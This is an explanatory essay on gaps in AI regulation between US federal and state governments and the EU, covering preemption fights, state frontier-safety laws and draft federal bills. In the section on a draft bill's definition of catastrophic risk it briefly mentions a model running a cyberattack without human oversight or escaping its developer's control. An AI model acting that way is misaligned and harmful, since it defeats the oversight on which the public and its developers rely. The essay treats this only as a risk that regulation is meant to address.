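# Jurisdictional gaps in AI governance and where dangerous activity migrates

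## How power over a technology is divided and how gaps arise

A regulatory gap exists when no authority has both the power and the duty to supervise an activity that could cause serious harm. Gaps arise easily when several governments share control of a technology, because each holds only part of the power. A state can inspect laboratories only within its borders, and a national agency may have authority over sales but not experiments. In AI governance, the problem mainly concerns frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They work in a few places and sell in many, and several levels of government can claim some authority over them. Critics of the current arrangements fear that dangerous work will take place where no authority has power over it, or that strict rules in one place will push the work to another with looser rules.

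Lawyers call a government's legal power to make or enforce rules on a matter its "competence". Constitutions and treaties divide competence differently in the United States and Europe, which affects where gaps can open.

### Washington and the states

The US Constitution lists the powers of Congress, and the Tenth Amendment reserves the rest to the states or the people. The states therefore keep a general power to govern for public health, safety and welfare, which American courts call the police power. The federal government has no such general power and must base each of its laws on a listed power.

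Congress regulates most industries under the Commerce Clause, which gives it power over trade among the states. Hickey, Adkins and colleagues explain in *Federalism-Based Limitations on Congressional Power* (2023) that the Supreme Court reads the clause to cover the channels of interstate commerce, the people and things that move through them, and even purely local economic activity if, added up across the country, it substantially affects interstate commerce. A company that trains a model in one state and sells access to it in the other forty-nine would fall well within that power. But in 1995 the Court struck down a federal ban on possessing a gun within 1,000 feet of a school, ruling that Congress had exceeded its commerce power.

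Congress also may not compel the states to enact or enforce a federal programme. The Constitution Annotated (2022), an official commentary, traces the modern rule against such "commandeering" to *New York v. United States*, a Supreme Court case from the 1990s. Congress can offer the states money instead, provided that the conditions are clear, relate to the purpose of the spending and do not amount to coercion. Congress can pass a statute that stops states from regulating a technology, but if it wants the technology supervised, it must create a federal regulator, pay the states to do the work, or leave them free to regulate and hope that they do.

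### Brussels and the member states

The EU starts from a similar idea, called conferral, under which the Union has only the powers that its members gave it by treaty. The *Consolidated version of the Treaty on European Union* leaves all other powers with the member states. The European Commission, the Union's executive, groups the conferred powers by how much they leave to national governments. Only the Union may legislate on the customs union or on competition rules for the single market. It may only support what the members do on industry, civil protection and education. Shared competences fall between these two groups and include the single market, consumer protection, energy and research. In these areas, a member state may legislate only to the extent that the Union has not.

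The *Treaty on the functioning of the European Union* (2020) by default treats any power conferred on the Union as shared with the member states, unless it lists that power in another category. Under the principle of subsidiarity, the Union may act in a shared area only if it can do so more effectively than the national governments. A single subject can also fall into more than one category. Some aspects of public health are a shared competence, while on others the Union can only provide support, so the subject of a law does not always determine who may pass it.

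The treaty makes national security the "sole responsibility" of each member state. The Union can regulate an AI model as a product on the single market when a hospital buys it, but has little or no power over the same model when an intelligence service runs it for national security. The American arrangement is nearly the reverse. In *AI Federalism*, an essay for the Institute for Law & AI, Bullock (2025) offers the rule of thumb that the federal claim is strongest on interstate commerce and national security, and the states' claim is strongest on local matters of health and safety.

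Enforcement also differs between the European Union and the United States. The EU treaty obliges member states to take any appropriate measure to carry out Union law, which Congress cannot demand of Texas or California. The Union can therefore write one set of rules and leave enforcement to 27 national governments, whose budgets and commitment vary.

### Ceilings and floors

In the United States, valid federal law overrides conflicting state law under the Constitution's Supremacy Clause. Lawyers call this preemption. According to *Federal Preemption* (Adkins, Pepper and Sykes, 2023), Congress can preempt state law expressly in a statute. If it doesn't, courts can infer preemption when federal regulation fills a field so completely that it leaves no room for state law, as the Supreme Court has held for nuclear safety; when a company could not obey both laws; or when the state law obstructs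 Congress's goals.

The key question about any preemption, when studying gaps, is how much power it leaves the states. A federal floor sets a minimum and lets states go further. ChangeLab Solutions, a public-health law organisation, gives the example of the Clean Water Act, which overrides state pollution standards weaker than the federal one and permits stricter ones. A federal ceiling forbids stricter rules, so the federal standard is the most any government may require.

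The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 blocked much state regulation of airlines while leaving little federal regulation in its place. Before 1978 a federal board controlled air fares and routes, and states could also regulate the carriers. Congress then decided to rely on competition. To stop the states from undoing that choice, it barred them, and their cities and counties, from enforcing any law "related to a price, route, or service of an air carrier". The Congressional Research Service's *Airline Deregulation Act of 1978* (2023) describes how broadly the courts have applied those words. In 1992 the Supreme Court held that state attorneys general could not use their ordinary consumer-protection laws against allegedly deceptive fare advertisements. It later let passengers sue an airline for breaking its own contract, but not under a state fraud statute. That left the federal Department of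 Transportation as the main protector of airline passengers, and in 2022 a group of 38 state attorneys general complained to Congress that the department was not protecting them adequately.

Even so, the ceiling was narrow. Bullock points out that most state law about aircraft survived, including rules on damaged luggage, airport zoning and the licensing of pilots. Unregulated air fares are also not a regulatory gap in the sense used here, because Congress left them to the market on purpose and an expensive ticket is not a serious harm. The same clause would create a gap if it covered a dangerous activity and a federal agency had the power to act but no duty to do so. The wording of a ceiling matters for AI because Congress is considering one. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft that would override state AI laws.

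The limits of a ceiling or a federally occupied field are often unclear until a court rules. The Supreme Court has a presumption that Congress does not mean to displace the states' police powers, but Adkins and colleagues show that it applies the presumption in some cases and ignores it in others. A cautious state agency may well avoid regulating areas that a judge could later declare federal.

### Three kinds of gap

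Activities escape supervision for different reasons. An invented company that makes an explosive battery compound can illustrate them.

A territorial gap arises when an activity takes place outside the territory a rule covers. Suppose one state requires a permit to make a chemical compound and its neighbour requires nothing. A company builds its plant in the neighbouring state, half a mile from the border and upwind of a city in the first state.

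A gap in responsibility arises when each of several authorities lacks clear power or expects another to act. Suppose a company stores a hazardous compound in parked railway wagons. The state fire marshal assumes anything on rails is a federal responsibility, while the federal rail agency considers a parked wagon a warehouse and leaves it to the state. As a result, nobody inspects the wagons or their contents.

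A trigger gap exists when a law applies only after an event, such as a sale or a large harm, and that event has not occurred. For example, a federal statute might let inspectors enter a company's plant only once the company offers a compound for sale. If the company spends three years making the compound by the tonne for its own tests, the inspectors have no right to enter during that time.

Distinguishing these gaps matters because they need different remedies. A law covering both states would deal with the plant at the border. It would not help with the railway wagons, which two authorities can already see; a legislature has to give one of them the duty. A nationwide law that applies only once a product is sold would still not cover the test stockpile. AI has a close counterpart to the stockpile, because developers run their models inside the company before releasing them, and sometimes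 never release them. Any law that applies only on release does not cover this internal use, which includes testing.

Gaps can also open unintentionally when a technology outgrows the division of powers over it, as electricity did in the early twentieth century. In Bullock's account, early power plants could serve only customers within a few miles, and cities did most of the regulating. States began to take over in 1907. Alternating current then let plants sell electricity over long distances, including across state lines, and courts struck down state rules on those interstate sales as unconstitutional. No federal regulator had authority over the sales until Congress passed the Federal Power Act of 1935, which put a federal commission in charge of interstate transmission and wholesale trade and left retail sales to the states.

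### Overlap, choice and movement

An overlap exists where two or more authorities have power over the same activity. Overlaps often leave no gap, but they can conceal a gap in responsibility because having the power to act does not oblige an authority to use it. The legal scholar Buzbee describes this as a "regulatory commons" problem, in which each of the many regulators that could address a social ill has an incentive to leave it alone, even when the public widely recognises the harm. A long list of agencies with jurisdiction over a technology is therefore poor evidence that any of them is supervising it.

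Companies choose locations for many reasons, including access to engineers, electricity, investors and lower taxes. The choice becomes forum shopping when a company makes it to be supervised by an authority it prefers. A company can do this without moving. For example, a bank can exchange one charter for another, or a manufacturer can take its product to a different approving body. Because motive is hard to observe from outside, the practical test is whether the company would have made the same choice if the rules had been identical everywhere.

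Rules can also shift an activity from place to place, and climate policy has the most developed vocabulary for this. The European Commission uses "carbon leakage" to describe companies that face strict climate policies moving production to countries with weaker limits, which moves their emissions too and may raise the global total. This is relocation, in which the same actor moves an activity to another jurisdiction. In displacement, the original actor does not move, but the activity stops or slows in one place and others take it up elsewhere. Mehling and Jakob, in *Subsidy-Related Aspects of the EU Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM)*, describe a case of displacement in which European goods lose market share abroad to goods from third countries whose production emits more.

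A count of departing firms captures relocation but misses displacement entirely. The distinction also affects what a government can do in response. The EU's carbon border mechanism extends the domestic carbon price to certain imports. This is an instance of extraterritorial reach, in which a law applies to conduct abroad because the product or effect of that conduct arrives at home. As Mehling and Jakob note, the mechanism makes no provision for exports, so it does not help European goods that lose out to dirtier ones in a third country. An AI law that applies to sales in the home market would have the same limit. It could bind a foreign developer only if that developer wanted customers there.

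### The companies and their several supervisors

The best-known frontier developers are American. OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters in San Francisco and Google in nearby Mountain View, though Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, is based in London. China's leading developers include DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI. The Next Web (2026), citing Stanford University's annual AI Index, reported that American companies produced 50 notable models in 2025 and Chinese companies produced 30, double their number the year before. "Notable" is a looser standard than "frontier", so these counts are only a rough guide to who leads. Investment is even more concentrated, with California alone receiving $218 billion of the $285.9 billion in private AI investment that went to the United States that year.

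An AI developer in San Francisco must follow the city's zoning and fire codes. California can regulate its conduct under the police power and has a law specifically for frontier developers. The federal government has authority over its interstate trade and exports. If the company offers a general-purpose model to customers in the EU, the European Commission's AI Office also supervises it under the EU's AI Act, even if the company has never trained a model in Europe. The training may take place in a data centre in another American state that has no law for frontier developers.

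### Where the positions part

There are three main views on how to divide this power. One group wants the highest level of government in each country or union to write a single set of rules, arguing that this brings uniformity and concentrates expertise. A second group prefers several regulators because they can experiment, and it expects one to catch what another misses. A third group doubts that any arrangement within one country or union is enough when the work can be done elsewhere, and wants rules that cross borders, through either agreements between governments or laws with extraterritorial reach. Parts of these views can be combined. For example, a person might want federal minimum standards, stricter state rules and a treaty.

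Much of the disagreement is about facts. People disagree about whether risky work moves when rules differ or companies mostly stay and comply, and whether federal and state regulators who share a field leave gaps between them. They also disagree about what firms do once they can choose their regulator, and what the AI laws now in force fail to cover. Another question is whether the owners of frontier development, which needs enormous data centres and scarce staff, could move it out of a jurisdiction if they wanted to.

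## The case for one set of rules per country or union

Supporters of central rules want a single standard for frontier AI, and most of their proposals would also bar member states from adding their own. The European Union has largely done this, because only the Commission may enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. In the United States it is still a proposal. Its main backers are the White House, Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and a coalition of technology companies. Some Democrats have joined them, notably Representative Lori Trahan of Massachusetts. The backers disagree about how strict the standard should be.

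### Why the centre

The draft *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property damage. The model might do this by helping someone make a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack with no meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control. Such harms would rarely stay in the state where the developer trained the model. If a model trained in Oregon shuts down hospitals in Ohio, the victims have no vote in Oregon. Oregon's legislature therefore has little reason to spend money protecting them, while Congress answers to voters in both states.

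Judging whether a model could help build a weapon also takes rare expertise and, often, classified information, which federal agencies have and state agencies mostly lack. Obernolte and Trahan's draft bill would have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office in the Commerce Department, evaluate AI systems and work with the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies. According to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions Great American AI Act (discussion draft)*, the bill would authorise $100 million a year for CAISI, up from $15 million now, and let it pay technical experts more than the normal federal scale. Fifty states could not each hire such a staff. The federal government has barely hired one itself on CAISI's current budget, so for now the argument depends on what the centre could become.

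The White House talks more about cost. In the Department of Justice memo *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (January 2026), the attorney general quoted President Trump's complaint about "a patchwork of 50 different regulatory regimes", which Trump considers hardest on start-ups. The memo contains no estimate of the cost, and the complaint fits some state laws much better than others. California's AB 2013 requires model developers of every size to publish summaries of their training data, and Trahan's office gives that as a reason to override it. The frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois are much alike, and they put their heaviest duties on a handful of companies with annual revenue above $500 million. Companies of that size can afford to review three similar statutes, so the cost argument depends mostly on what other states may do next.

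Supporters also say a single standard would close gaps in responsibility. If Congress gives one agency the duty to act, voters and courts know whom to hold accountable.

Finally, one state with weak rules can undermine the protection that other states' rules provide. Suppose forty-nine states require safety testing and a developer trains its model in the fiftieth. If the model then helps someone release a pathogen, the disease can spread to the states that required testing. How much this matters depends on whether those states' laws apply based on where the developer is located or where it sells its model.

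These arguments support different kinds of statute. Cross-border harm and the risk of a state with weak rules justify only a federal floor, which states could exceed. The main argument for a ceiling is the cost of complying with many rulebooks, though the wish for a single accountable agency adds some support. Someone who worries mainly about catastrophe could accept most of the case for central rules and still see no reason to stop New York from going further.

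### Light rules and strict rules

Much of the push for uniformity has come from people who want few rules of any kind. In 2025 Senator Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, tried to put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into a budget bill. It would have barred most state regulation without creating a federal substitute. The Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. In September 2025 Cruz published a framework that included a pledge to prevent a "patchwork of burdensome AI regulation", according to Roll Call's *Ted Cruz looks to advance Trump AI strategy with new framework* (2025). Technology companies, with support from the White House's AI chief, then tried and failed to attach preemption of state AI laws to the annual defence bill. Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025) quotes the House majority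 leader, Steve Scalise, conceding on 2 December that the defence bill "wasn't the best place" for it.

Transformer's *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle* attributes both failures to the lack of a meaningful federal standard. Child-safety groups, AI safety advocates, allies of Steve Bannon and supporters of Bernie Sanders all opposed giving up state laws with nothing in return, though later proposals in Congress have offered more.

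People who want strict national rules see preemption as a concession they must make to get them. Senator Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, has insisted in negotiations that developers work with government experts to verify and test their models. Obernolte and Trahan hold positions between hers and the White House's. Cruz has shifted his position, and by September 2026 he was negotiating with Klobuchar over a bill that could let the federal government block a model's release. Companies also disagree with one another. Anthropic has argued that courts should read any preemption clause narrowly and resolve doubts in favour of the states.

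### The executive order and the Colorado case

On 11 December 2025, nine days after Scalise's concession, Trump signed Executive Order 14365. A president cannot override state statutes without authority from the Constitution or Congress, so Trump directed federal agencies to act against them. He told the attorney general to form a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. He told the Commerce Department to identify "onerous" state laws, and he made states with such laws ineligible for part of their federal broadband money. The Federal Communications Commission was to consider displacing conflicting state laws with a national disclosure standard for AI models. He also asked the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to explain when its power over deceptive business practices preempts state AI laws.

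Jung (2026), a lawyer at the think tank TechFreedom who favours federal preemption, tracked the results in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*. Of the agencies with a deadline of 11 March 2026, only the Justice Department met it. By late June, Commerce had still not published its list of onerous laws. This also held up the Federal Communications Commission, whose 90-day deadline runs from the list's publication. On 1 July, the FTC voted to seek comment on a draft statement that federal law impliedly preempts a law like Colorado's wherever the two conflict. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that the agency has no authority to preempt state law. The statement was still a proposal in late November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

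The task force's first case was in Colorado. A 2024 state law against "algorithmic discrimination" required the makers and users of AI for sensitive matters, such as mortgages and hiring, to disclose certain information. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued to block the law on 9 April 2026, and the Justice Department joined the suit two weeks later. Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* reports that the department objected to the law's exemption for algorithms designed to advance diversity or redress historic discrimination. Colorado's attorney general agreed to pause enforcement the day the department joined, and the court blocked enforcement three days later. On 14 May the governor signed a narrower replacement, before any court had ruled on the constitutional claims.

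Jung counts this as the task force's first win, and the lawsuit may well have made the legislature act sooner. But he also explains why litigation cannot create a national standard. Each suit attacks one law, the plaintiff must prove that law unconstitutional, and in Colorado the department relied on a private company to sue first. The case also had little to do with catastrophic risk, since the Colorado law was about discrimination. Other states were not deterred, and in June, six months after the order, ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations, but some states are forging* (2026) found that states were increasingly regulating AI.

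### Do state AI laws burden interstate commerce?

The order also relies on a constitutional argument. Courts have long inferred from the Commerce Clause that states may not unduly obstruct trade among themselves, even where Congress has passed no law. Lawyers call this limit the dormant Commerce Clause. For AI, the argument is that developers sell the same model everywhere because training a separate version for each state would be impractical. A New York rule about training would therefore also govern the model that a customer in Texas uses, and New York would be making policy for the whole country, which is Congress's job.

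The Supreme Court faced a similar argument in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California voters had banned the sale of pork from the offspring of sows kept very tightly confined, wherever the farm was. California raises few pigs but buys about 13% of the country's pork, so farmers in other states bore most of the cost. The producers argued that the ban in effect regulated farms in other states, and that its burden on trade far outweighed any benefit to Californians. They did not accuse California of favouring its own farmers.

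All nine justices refused to adopt a rule that would strike down nearly every state law with the practical effect of controlling business in other states. Five voted to dismiss the producers' claim that the law's costs were excessive, while four would have let them try to prove it. The decision weakens the White House's argument, because state frontier laws look easier to defend than the pork law. They apply to large developers wherever they are based, and California's law falls heavily on companies headquartered there. The states can also claim to be protecting their residents' lives, a weightier local interest than an objection to how farmers in other states treat pigs.

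Challengers' best argument is about cost. Five justices, including one who voted to dismiss the case, thought the producers had plausibly described a substantial burden on trade. It is also harder to maintain separate versions of a frontier model for separate markets than to keep separate herds. If two states demanded incompatible training methods, a developer might have a strong case. But so far the state frontier laws mostly require plans, reports and, in Illinois, audits, and a company can usually satisfy all of them by following the strictest. For example, California allows 15 days to report most critical safety incidents, while New York and Illinois allow 72 hours, so a developer that reports within 72 hours meets all three deadlines.

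A victory in court could also open a regulatory gap, because a judge can void a state's safety law but cannot create a federal agency to take over the work. Only Congress can override the state law and create the agency at the same time.

### The bills in Congress

Obernolte and Trahan released the Great American AI Act on 4 June 2026 as a 269-page discussion draft. They took most of its safety rules from the laws of California, New York and Illinois. Large frontier developers would have to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk, report critical safety incidents to CAISI, and hire CAISI-licensed auditors within a year of enactment and every six months after that. Fines could reach $1 million per violation, with each day counted as a separate violation.

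In return, states could not enforce any law that specifically regulates the development of an AI model. This bar would last three years, which Trahan's office says would force Congress to return to the subject. States would keep their general laws on matters such as civil rights, privacy and product liability, as well as their rules on what happens after a company deploys a model. Their attorneys general could also enforce the federal standard and see the audit results. Trahan's office says this would keep the federal government from becoming "a single point of failure", and in saying so it concedes a good deal to people who want several regulators.

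The line between development and deployment is hard to draw. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* gives the example of a state chatbot law. The law probably survives if it covers how a company offers its chatbot to the public, but a court might treat it as a rule about development and strike it down if compliance means training or testing the underlying model differently before release.

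The same line affects internal use. Obernolte and Trahan define "deploy" as making a model available to a third party for use or modification. A model that a company uses only internally would not be deployed in that sense, so a state safety law aimed at it would probably count as a law on development, leaving supervision to the federal rules. The draft would require developers to address internal use in their published plans, and CAISI would receive confidential reports of catastrophic risks arising from it. But if CAISI lacked the staff to read those reports, states could not respond with their own safety laws for three years.

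Reactions were mixed. Representative Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat who co-chairs a House commission on AI, denounced all efforts to preempt the states. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group complained the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The sponsors spent seven weeks revising the parts that concern the Commerce Department, and on 23 July Obernolte introduced the result as the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925.

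The new bill would give oversight to an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security and set developers' duties according to their size. Its narrower preemption would bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on developers for risk transparency, third-party auditing and incident reporting, rather than displace all state law on model development. It would not preempt state rules for companies that deploy AI, state protections for minors or the states' own purchasing rules.

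The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *What They're Saying* collects praise for the bill, so the sample is friendly, but it covers a wide range of views. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation liked the bill as "light-touch" regulation. Bullock called it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction", though he wanted some flaws fixed. The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute, which works on auditing, wanted Congress to leave state laws in force until their federal replacements are ready. If preemption begins at enactment and federal audits begin a year later, nobody has a duty to audit during that year.

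By December 2026 the FRONTIER Act had not become law. Trahan proposed in November to let stricter state laws stand, which would make the federal rules a minimum instead of a maximum. The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the new Congress meets in January, and its sponsors would then have to reintroduce it.

Senate negotiators discussed going further than either House text. Rozen (2026), in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*, reported on a proposed "duty of care" that would require companies to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The federal government could block the release of certain models, and companies could contest that decision in federal court. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) adds that the commerce secretary might gain the power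 to request proof that developers were taking reasonable steps. The bill would also override state AI laws. Of all the American proposals, this one comes closest to uniform strict rules. But the power to block releases would not apply to a model that its developer never releases, so whether the bill covered internal use would depend on how the senators worded the duty of care.

They may never publish that wording. Stan reported in mid-September that no text had appeared and the negotiators were arguing over who should run the safety tests. The talks had stalled by the end of the month. Cruz told Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, that any committee vote would have to wait until the weeks between the November election and the new Congress. Democrats then won both chambers, so Cruz will lose the chairmanship in January. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue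 Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to outlast the election but thinks the new Congress could produce a federal standard.

### Would strict rules drive developers abroad?

Supporters of light national rules also argue that strict ones would send AI development to other countries. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) collects examples. OpenAI warned the US government in 2025 that "regulatory arbitrage" would move development to places with minimal oversight. It told British officials that companies choose where to train models partly by ease of compliance. In a survey by Tech Nation, a British start-up network, 43% of founders in the UK said they were considering moving their headquarters abroad. But that figure measures intentions and covers many kinds of technology company.

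These examples all concern relocation, but most discussion of a race with China is about displacement, in which Chinese developers overtake American developers slowed by rules.

Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, calls the resulting policy the "Regulation Sacrifice". He argues that it makes sense only if a lead won through speed will last, if rules slow developers enough to matter, and if being first makes a country safer on balance. He rejects all three assumptions. Against the first, he cites a public ranking of chatbots in which the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. He argues that a country that gives up safety rules for such a short-lived lead takes on permanent risks for a temporary benefit. But a delay of a few months could be enough to lose a narrow lead, so Abiri's case depends heavily on showing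 that good rules cause little delay.

Abiri's best evidence is that China regulates too. Since 2023 it has required security assessments for public generative AI services, and Baidu's chatbot waited about six months for approval. A developer that moved to China would therefore still face regulation. His opponents can also use this example, since six months is a long time in AI. For Europe, Abiri relies on the legal scholar Anu Bradford, who attributes the continent's technology gap mainly to shallow capital markets, harsh bankruptcy rules, restrictive immigration policy and rigid labour markets, and less to digital regulation.

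Abiri's evidence from other industries is weaker. The median review time for new drugs in the United States fell from 26.6 months to about 9.9 after Congress reformed the process, partly by charging drug companies fees to help fund it. This shows that a well-funded regulator with deadlines works faster than a poorly funded one, but not that regulation causes drug companies no delay. Abiri also cites a British scheme that lets financial firms test products under supervision. Approval came 40% faster than usual, but the firms had applied to take part and may have been unusually well prepared.

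Even if OpenAI's warning is right, it counts against strict rules at any level of government, and most strongly against national ones. A developer that dislikes California's law can move to Texas and keep its American staff, investors and customers, but it would have to leave the country to escape a federal law on development.

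## The case for several regulators at once

Most defenders of state AI law also want Congress to act, but they object to a federal ceiling. They argue that states often legislate when Congress does not, and that a second authority can catch what the first misses. They also argue that a ceiling creates its own gap if it displaces state rules without adequately replacing them.

The people with the most at stake are the legislators who wrote the state frontier laws: Senator Scott Wiener in California, Assemblymember Alex Bores in New York and Representative Daniel Didech in Illinois. State attorneys general have mostly taken the same side. Forty of them, from both parties, wrote to Congress in May 2025 to oppose the ten-year moratorium. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) makes the most detailed legal argument against a broad ceiling, although Bullock also wants a strong federal regulator.

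### The states' objections

The Great American AI Act, which Obernolte and Trahan released in draft in June 2026, revived the dispute. Later that month, more than 200 state lawmakers of both parties from 42 states signed an open letter against any preemption of state AI laws. Route Fifty's *Worries mount about another state AI law preemption* quotes the letter, whose signatories feared that a ban on state laws about AI development would also block rules on models trained on copyrighted works or child abuse material, rules against discrimination, and privacy protections. They also expected technology companies to use the ban in court to challenge laws its drafters had never meant it to cover.

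The lawmakers wrote that the draft would override state laws "without implementing a federal framework to replace current state protections". That is wrong about catastrophic risk, for which the draft included federal safety plans, incident reports and audits. The criticism is more accurate on child safety and discrimination, where the draft offered no comparable federal rules, though states would have kept their general civil-rights and privacy laws.

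Zephyr Teachout, a law professor at Fordham University, objected that self-government requires people to be able to respond "in real time" to a technology this important. Her argument applies best to harms that stay inside a state, and less well to a pathogen or a cyberattack that crosses state lines.

The claim about speed has the best support. Route Fifty notes that states acted on child safety, elections, worker safety and surveillance while Congress passed little. Three states have also enacted frontier safety laws, while Congress has not.

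In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), the advocacy group that had released the lawmakers' letter, wrote to the Senate's leaders with a coalition that included Consumer Reports, Common Sense Media and the Institute for Family Studies. They asked for binding government safety standards, mandatory independent audits, and a federal floor that states could exceed. They also asked for more examination of models before companies deploy them "both internally and externally", so a law that met that request would cover internal use.

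### What a second regulator adds

The political scientist Martin Landau published the classic defence of overlapping government in 1969. He argued that a system with spare parts can be more reliable than any one of its parts, whereas reformers of his day tended to treat duplication as waste. He counted federalism and the separation of powers as useful redundancy. Redundancy helps only if the parts fail independently. A car with two brake circuits can still stop if one of them leaks, as long as the leak does not drain the other.

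Suppose one regulator catches 70% of the serious safety failures at the companies it supervises. A second regulator, equally good and fully independent, will miss 30% of the failures that got past the first. Together they miss 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%, and catch 91%. A third would raise the total to 97.3%. The second regulator adds 21 percentage points and the third only about six, so this reasoning supports having a few regulators much more strongly than having fifty.

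Now suppose each regulator relaxes because it knows the other is watching, and its detection rate falls to 40%. Together they miss 0.6 × 0.6, or 36%, and catch 64%, which is less than the 70% one diligent regulator would catch alone. The break-even point is about 45%, because two regulators at that rate together miss about 30%, the same as one regulator at 70%. Each can therefore lose roughly a third of its effectiveness before the pair does worse than a single diligent regulator.

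Independence is also hard to achieve. Suppose a company conceals a fifth of its failures so well that no outsider could find them. A regulator that detects 70% of all failures must then catch 87.5% of the visible ones. Two such regulators would catch over 98% of the visible failures but less than 79% of the total, so the second adds only about nine points. The state frontier laws raise this concern because they rely heavily on plans and reports that developers write themselves. An official in Albany who reads the same safety plan as an official in Sacramento will probably overlook the same omissions.

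A second regulator is more useful when it has its own source of information, such as audits, whistleblowers or tests it runs itself. California's air regulator, for example, helped expose Volkswagen's cheating on diesel emissions partly by running its own tests.

It also helps if the two authorities' laws apply to different companies. The June draft set its federal thresholds by revenue alone, so a laboratory with billions of dollars from investors and no sales could have trained frontier models without any obligations under it. *Congress moves at tech pace* calls this the "Ilya loophole", presumably after Ilya Sutskever, the OpenAI co-founder whose next company raised billions before it had a product. California already required incident reports from any developer above a computing threshold, including those the draft missed for lack of revenue, but the draft's ceiling would probably have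 displaced that requirement. The sponsors closed the loophole in July, when they turned the draft into the FRONTIER Act. According to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the Act defines a frontier developer as any entity in interstate or foreign commerce that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

Having several regulators means more safe releases are wrongly blocked if each regulator can stop a release as well as inspect it. If two regulators each wrongly block 10% of safe releases, and their mistakes are independent, together they block 19%. Overlapping inspection powers are therefore easier to defend than overlapping vetoes.

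### Overlap and underlap

In a 2006 article, the legal scholar Jacob Gersen examined overlapping and underlapping jurisdiction from the legislature's perspective. A statute can assign a matter to one agency or several, and it can leave part of the matter to no agency, which Gersen called underlap. Underlap is a regulatory gap when the part left out is dangerous. Gersen also argued that overlap can serve Congress well, because agencies competing for authority have a reason to build expertise and use it. According to a review in Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, Jody Freeman and Jim Rossi's survey of related work covers game-theoretic models of how Congress might gain from redundant jurisdiction.

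Competition should make regulators work harder, but they may also work less if they can rely on one another. Which effect is stronger probably depends on who gets credit for catching a failure and who gets blamed for missing it, and the wording of a statute can influence that. Gersen (2014), in *Administrative Law Goes to Wall Street*, returned to shared jurisdiction after the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 overhaul of American financial regulation. The act makes the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau the primary enforcer of federal consumer law against the largest banks. Another federal regulator can recommend a case to the bureau and start proceedings itself if the bureau has not done so within 120 days.

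Gersen's 2006 analysis mainly concerned federal agencies, whose powers Congress can rearrange as it likes. States have their own power to protect health and safety, so whether AI regulation overlaps or leaves gaps depends on how far Congress preempts state law. If Congress creates a federal regulator and leaves state law alone, federal and state authority overlap. If it preempts state law across a wider field than the federal regulator covers, it creates underlap, where neither the states nor the federal regulator has authority over some activities.

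### Bullock's critique of the Great American AI Act

Bullock thought the June draft made the second mistake. He called it the best federal framework for frontier AI yet proposed, but "net-negative" as written.

He concedes several points to supporters of central rules. Illinois requires audits, but its law gives no agency explicit power to define a proper audit, and developers pay their own auditors. He expects auditors to compete to cause their customers the least trouble. In California, xAI meets its legal duty with a cursory safety plan, and the state has no realistic way to demand a better one. Under the draft, the Commerce Department could have set minimum standards for audits and plans. He also argues that if AI becomes a serious national security problem, only the federal government will be able to handle it, and that the government needs to start building the expertise now.

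He objects mainly to the draft's concession, a three-year bar on state laws "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. The draft defined development to include choosing training objectives, training and fine-tuning a model, and deciding before deployment whether the model is safe enough. No existing preemption statute uses the phrase "specifically regulating". A court could read it to cover only laws that regulate development by name, or to cover any law that in practice controls how developers build their models.

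Bullock expects courts to ask the practical question, and he relies on the Supreme Court's 2012 decision in *National Meat Association v. Harris*. Federal law bars states from adding their own rules for how slaughterhouses operate. California had banned the sale of meat from pigs that could not walk, and the Court held that such a ban "functions as a command to slaughterhouses". If the Court had let the ban stand, any state could have regulated slaughterhouses by rewriting its rules as rules about sales. The pork case that California won in 2023 was different because no federal statute barred the state's law.

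On this reading, the draft would have displaced much more than the three frontier safety laws. Bullock thinks it would almost certainly have displaced a Texas law against developing AI with the intent to produce child sexual abuse material, and the narrower law that replaced Colorado's discrimination statute. It might also have displaced many state laws on chatbots and children, such as Idaho's.

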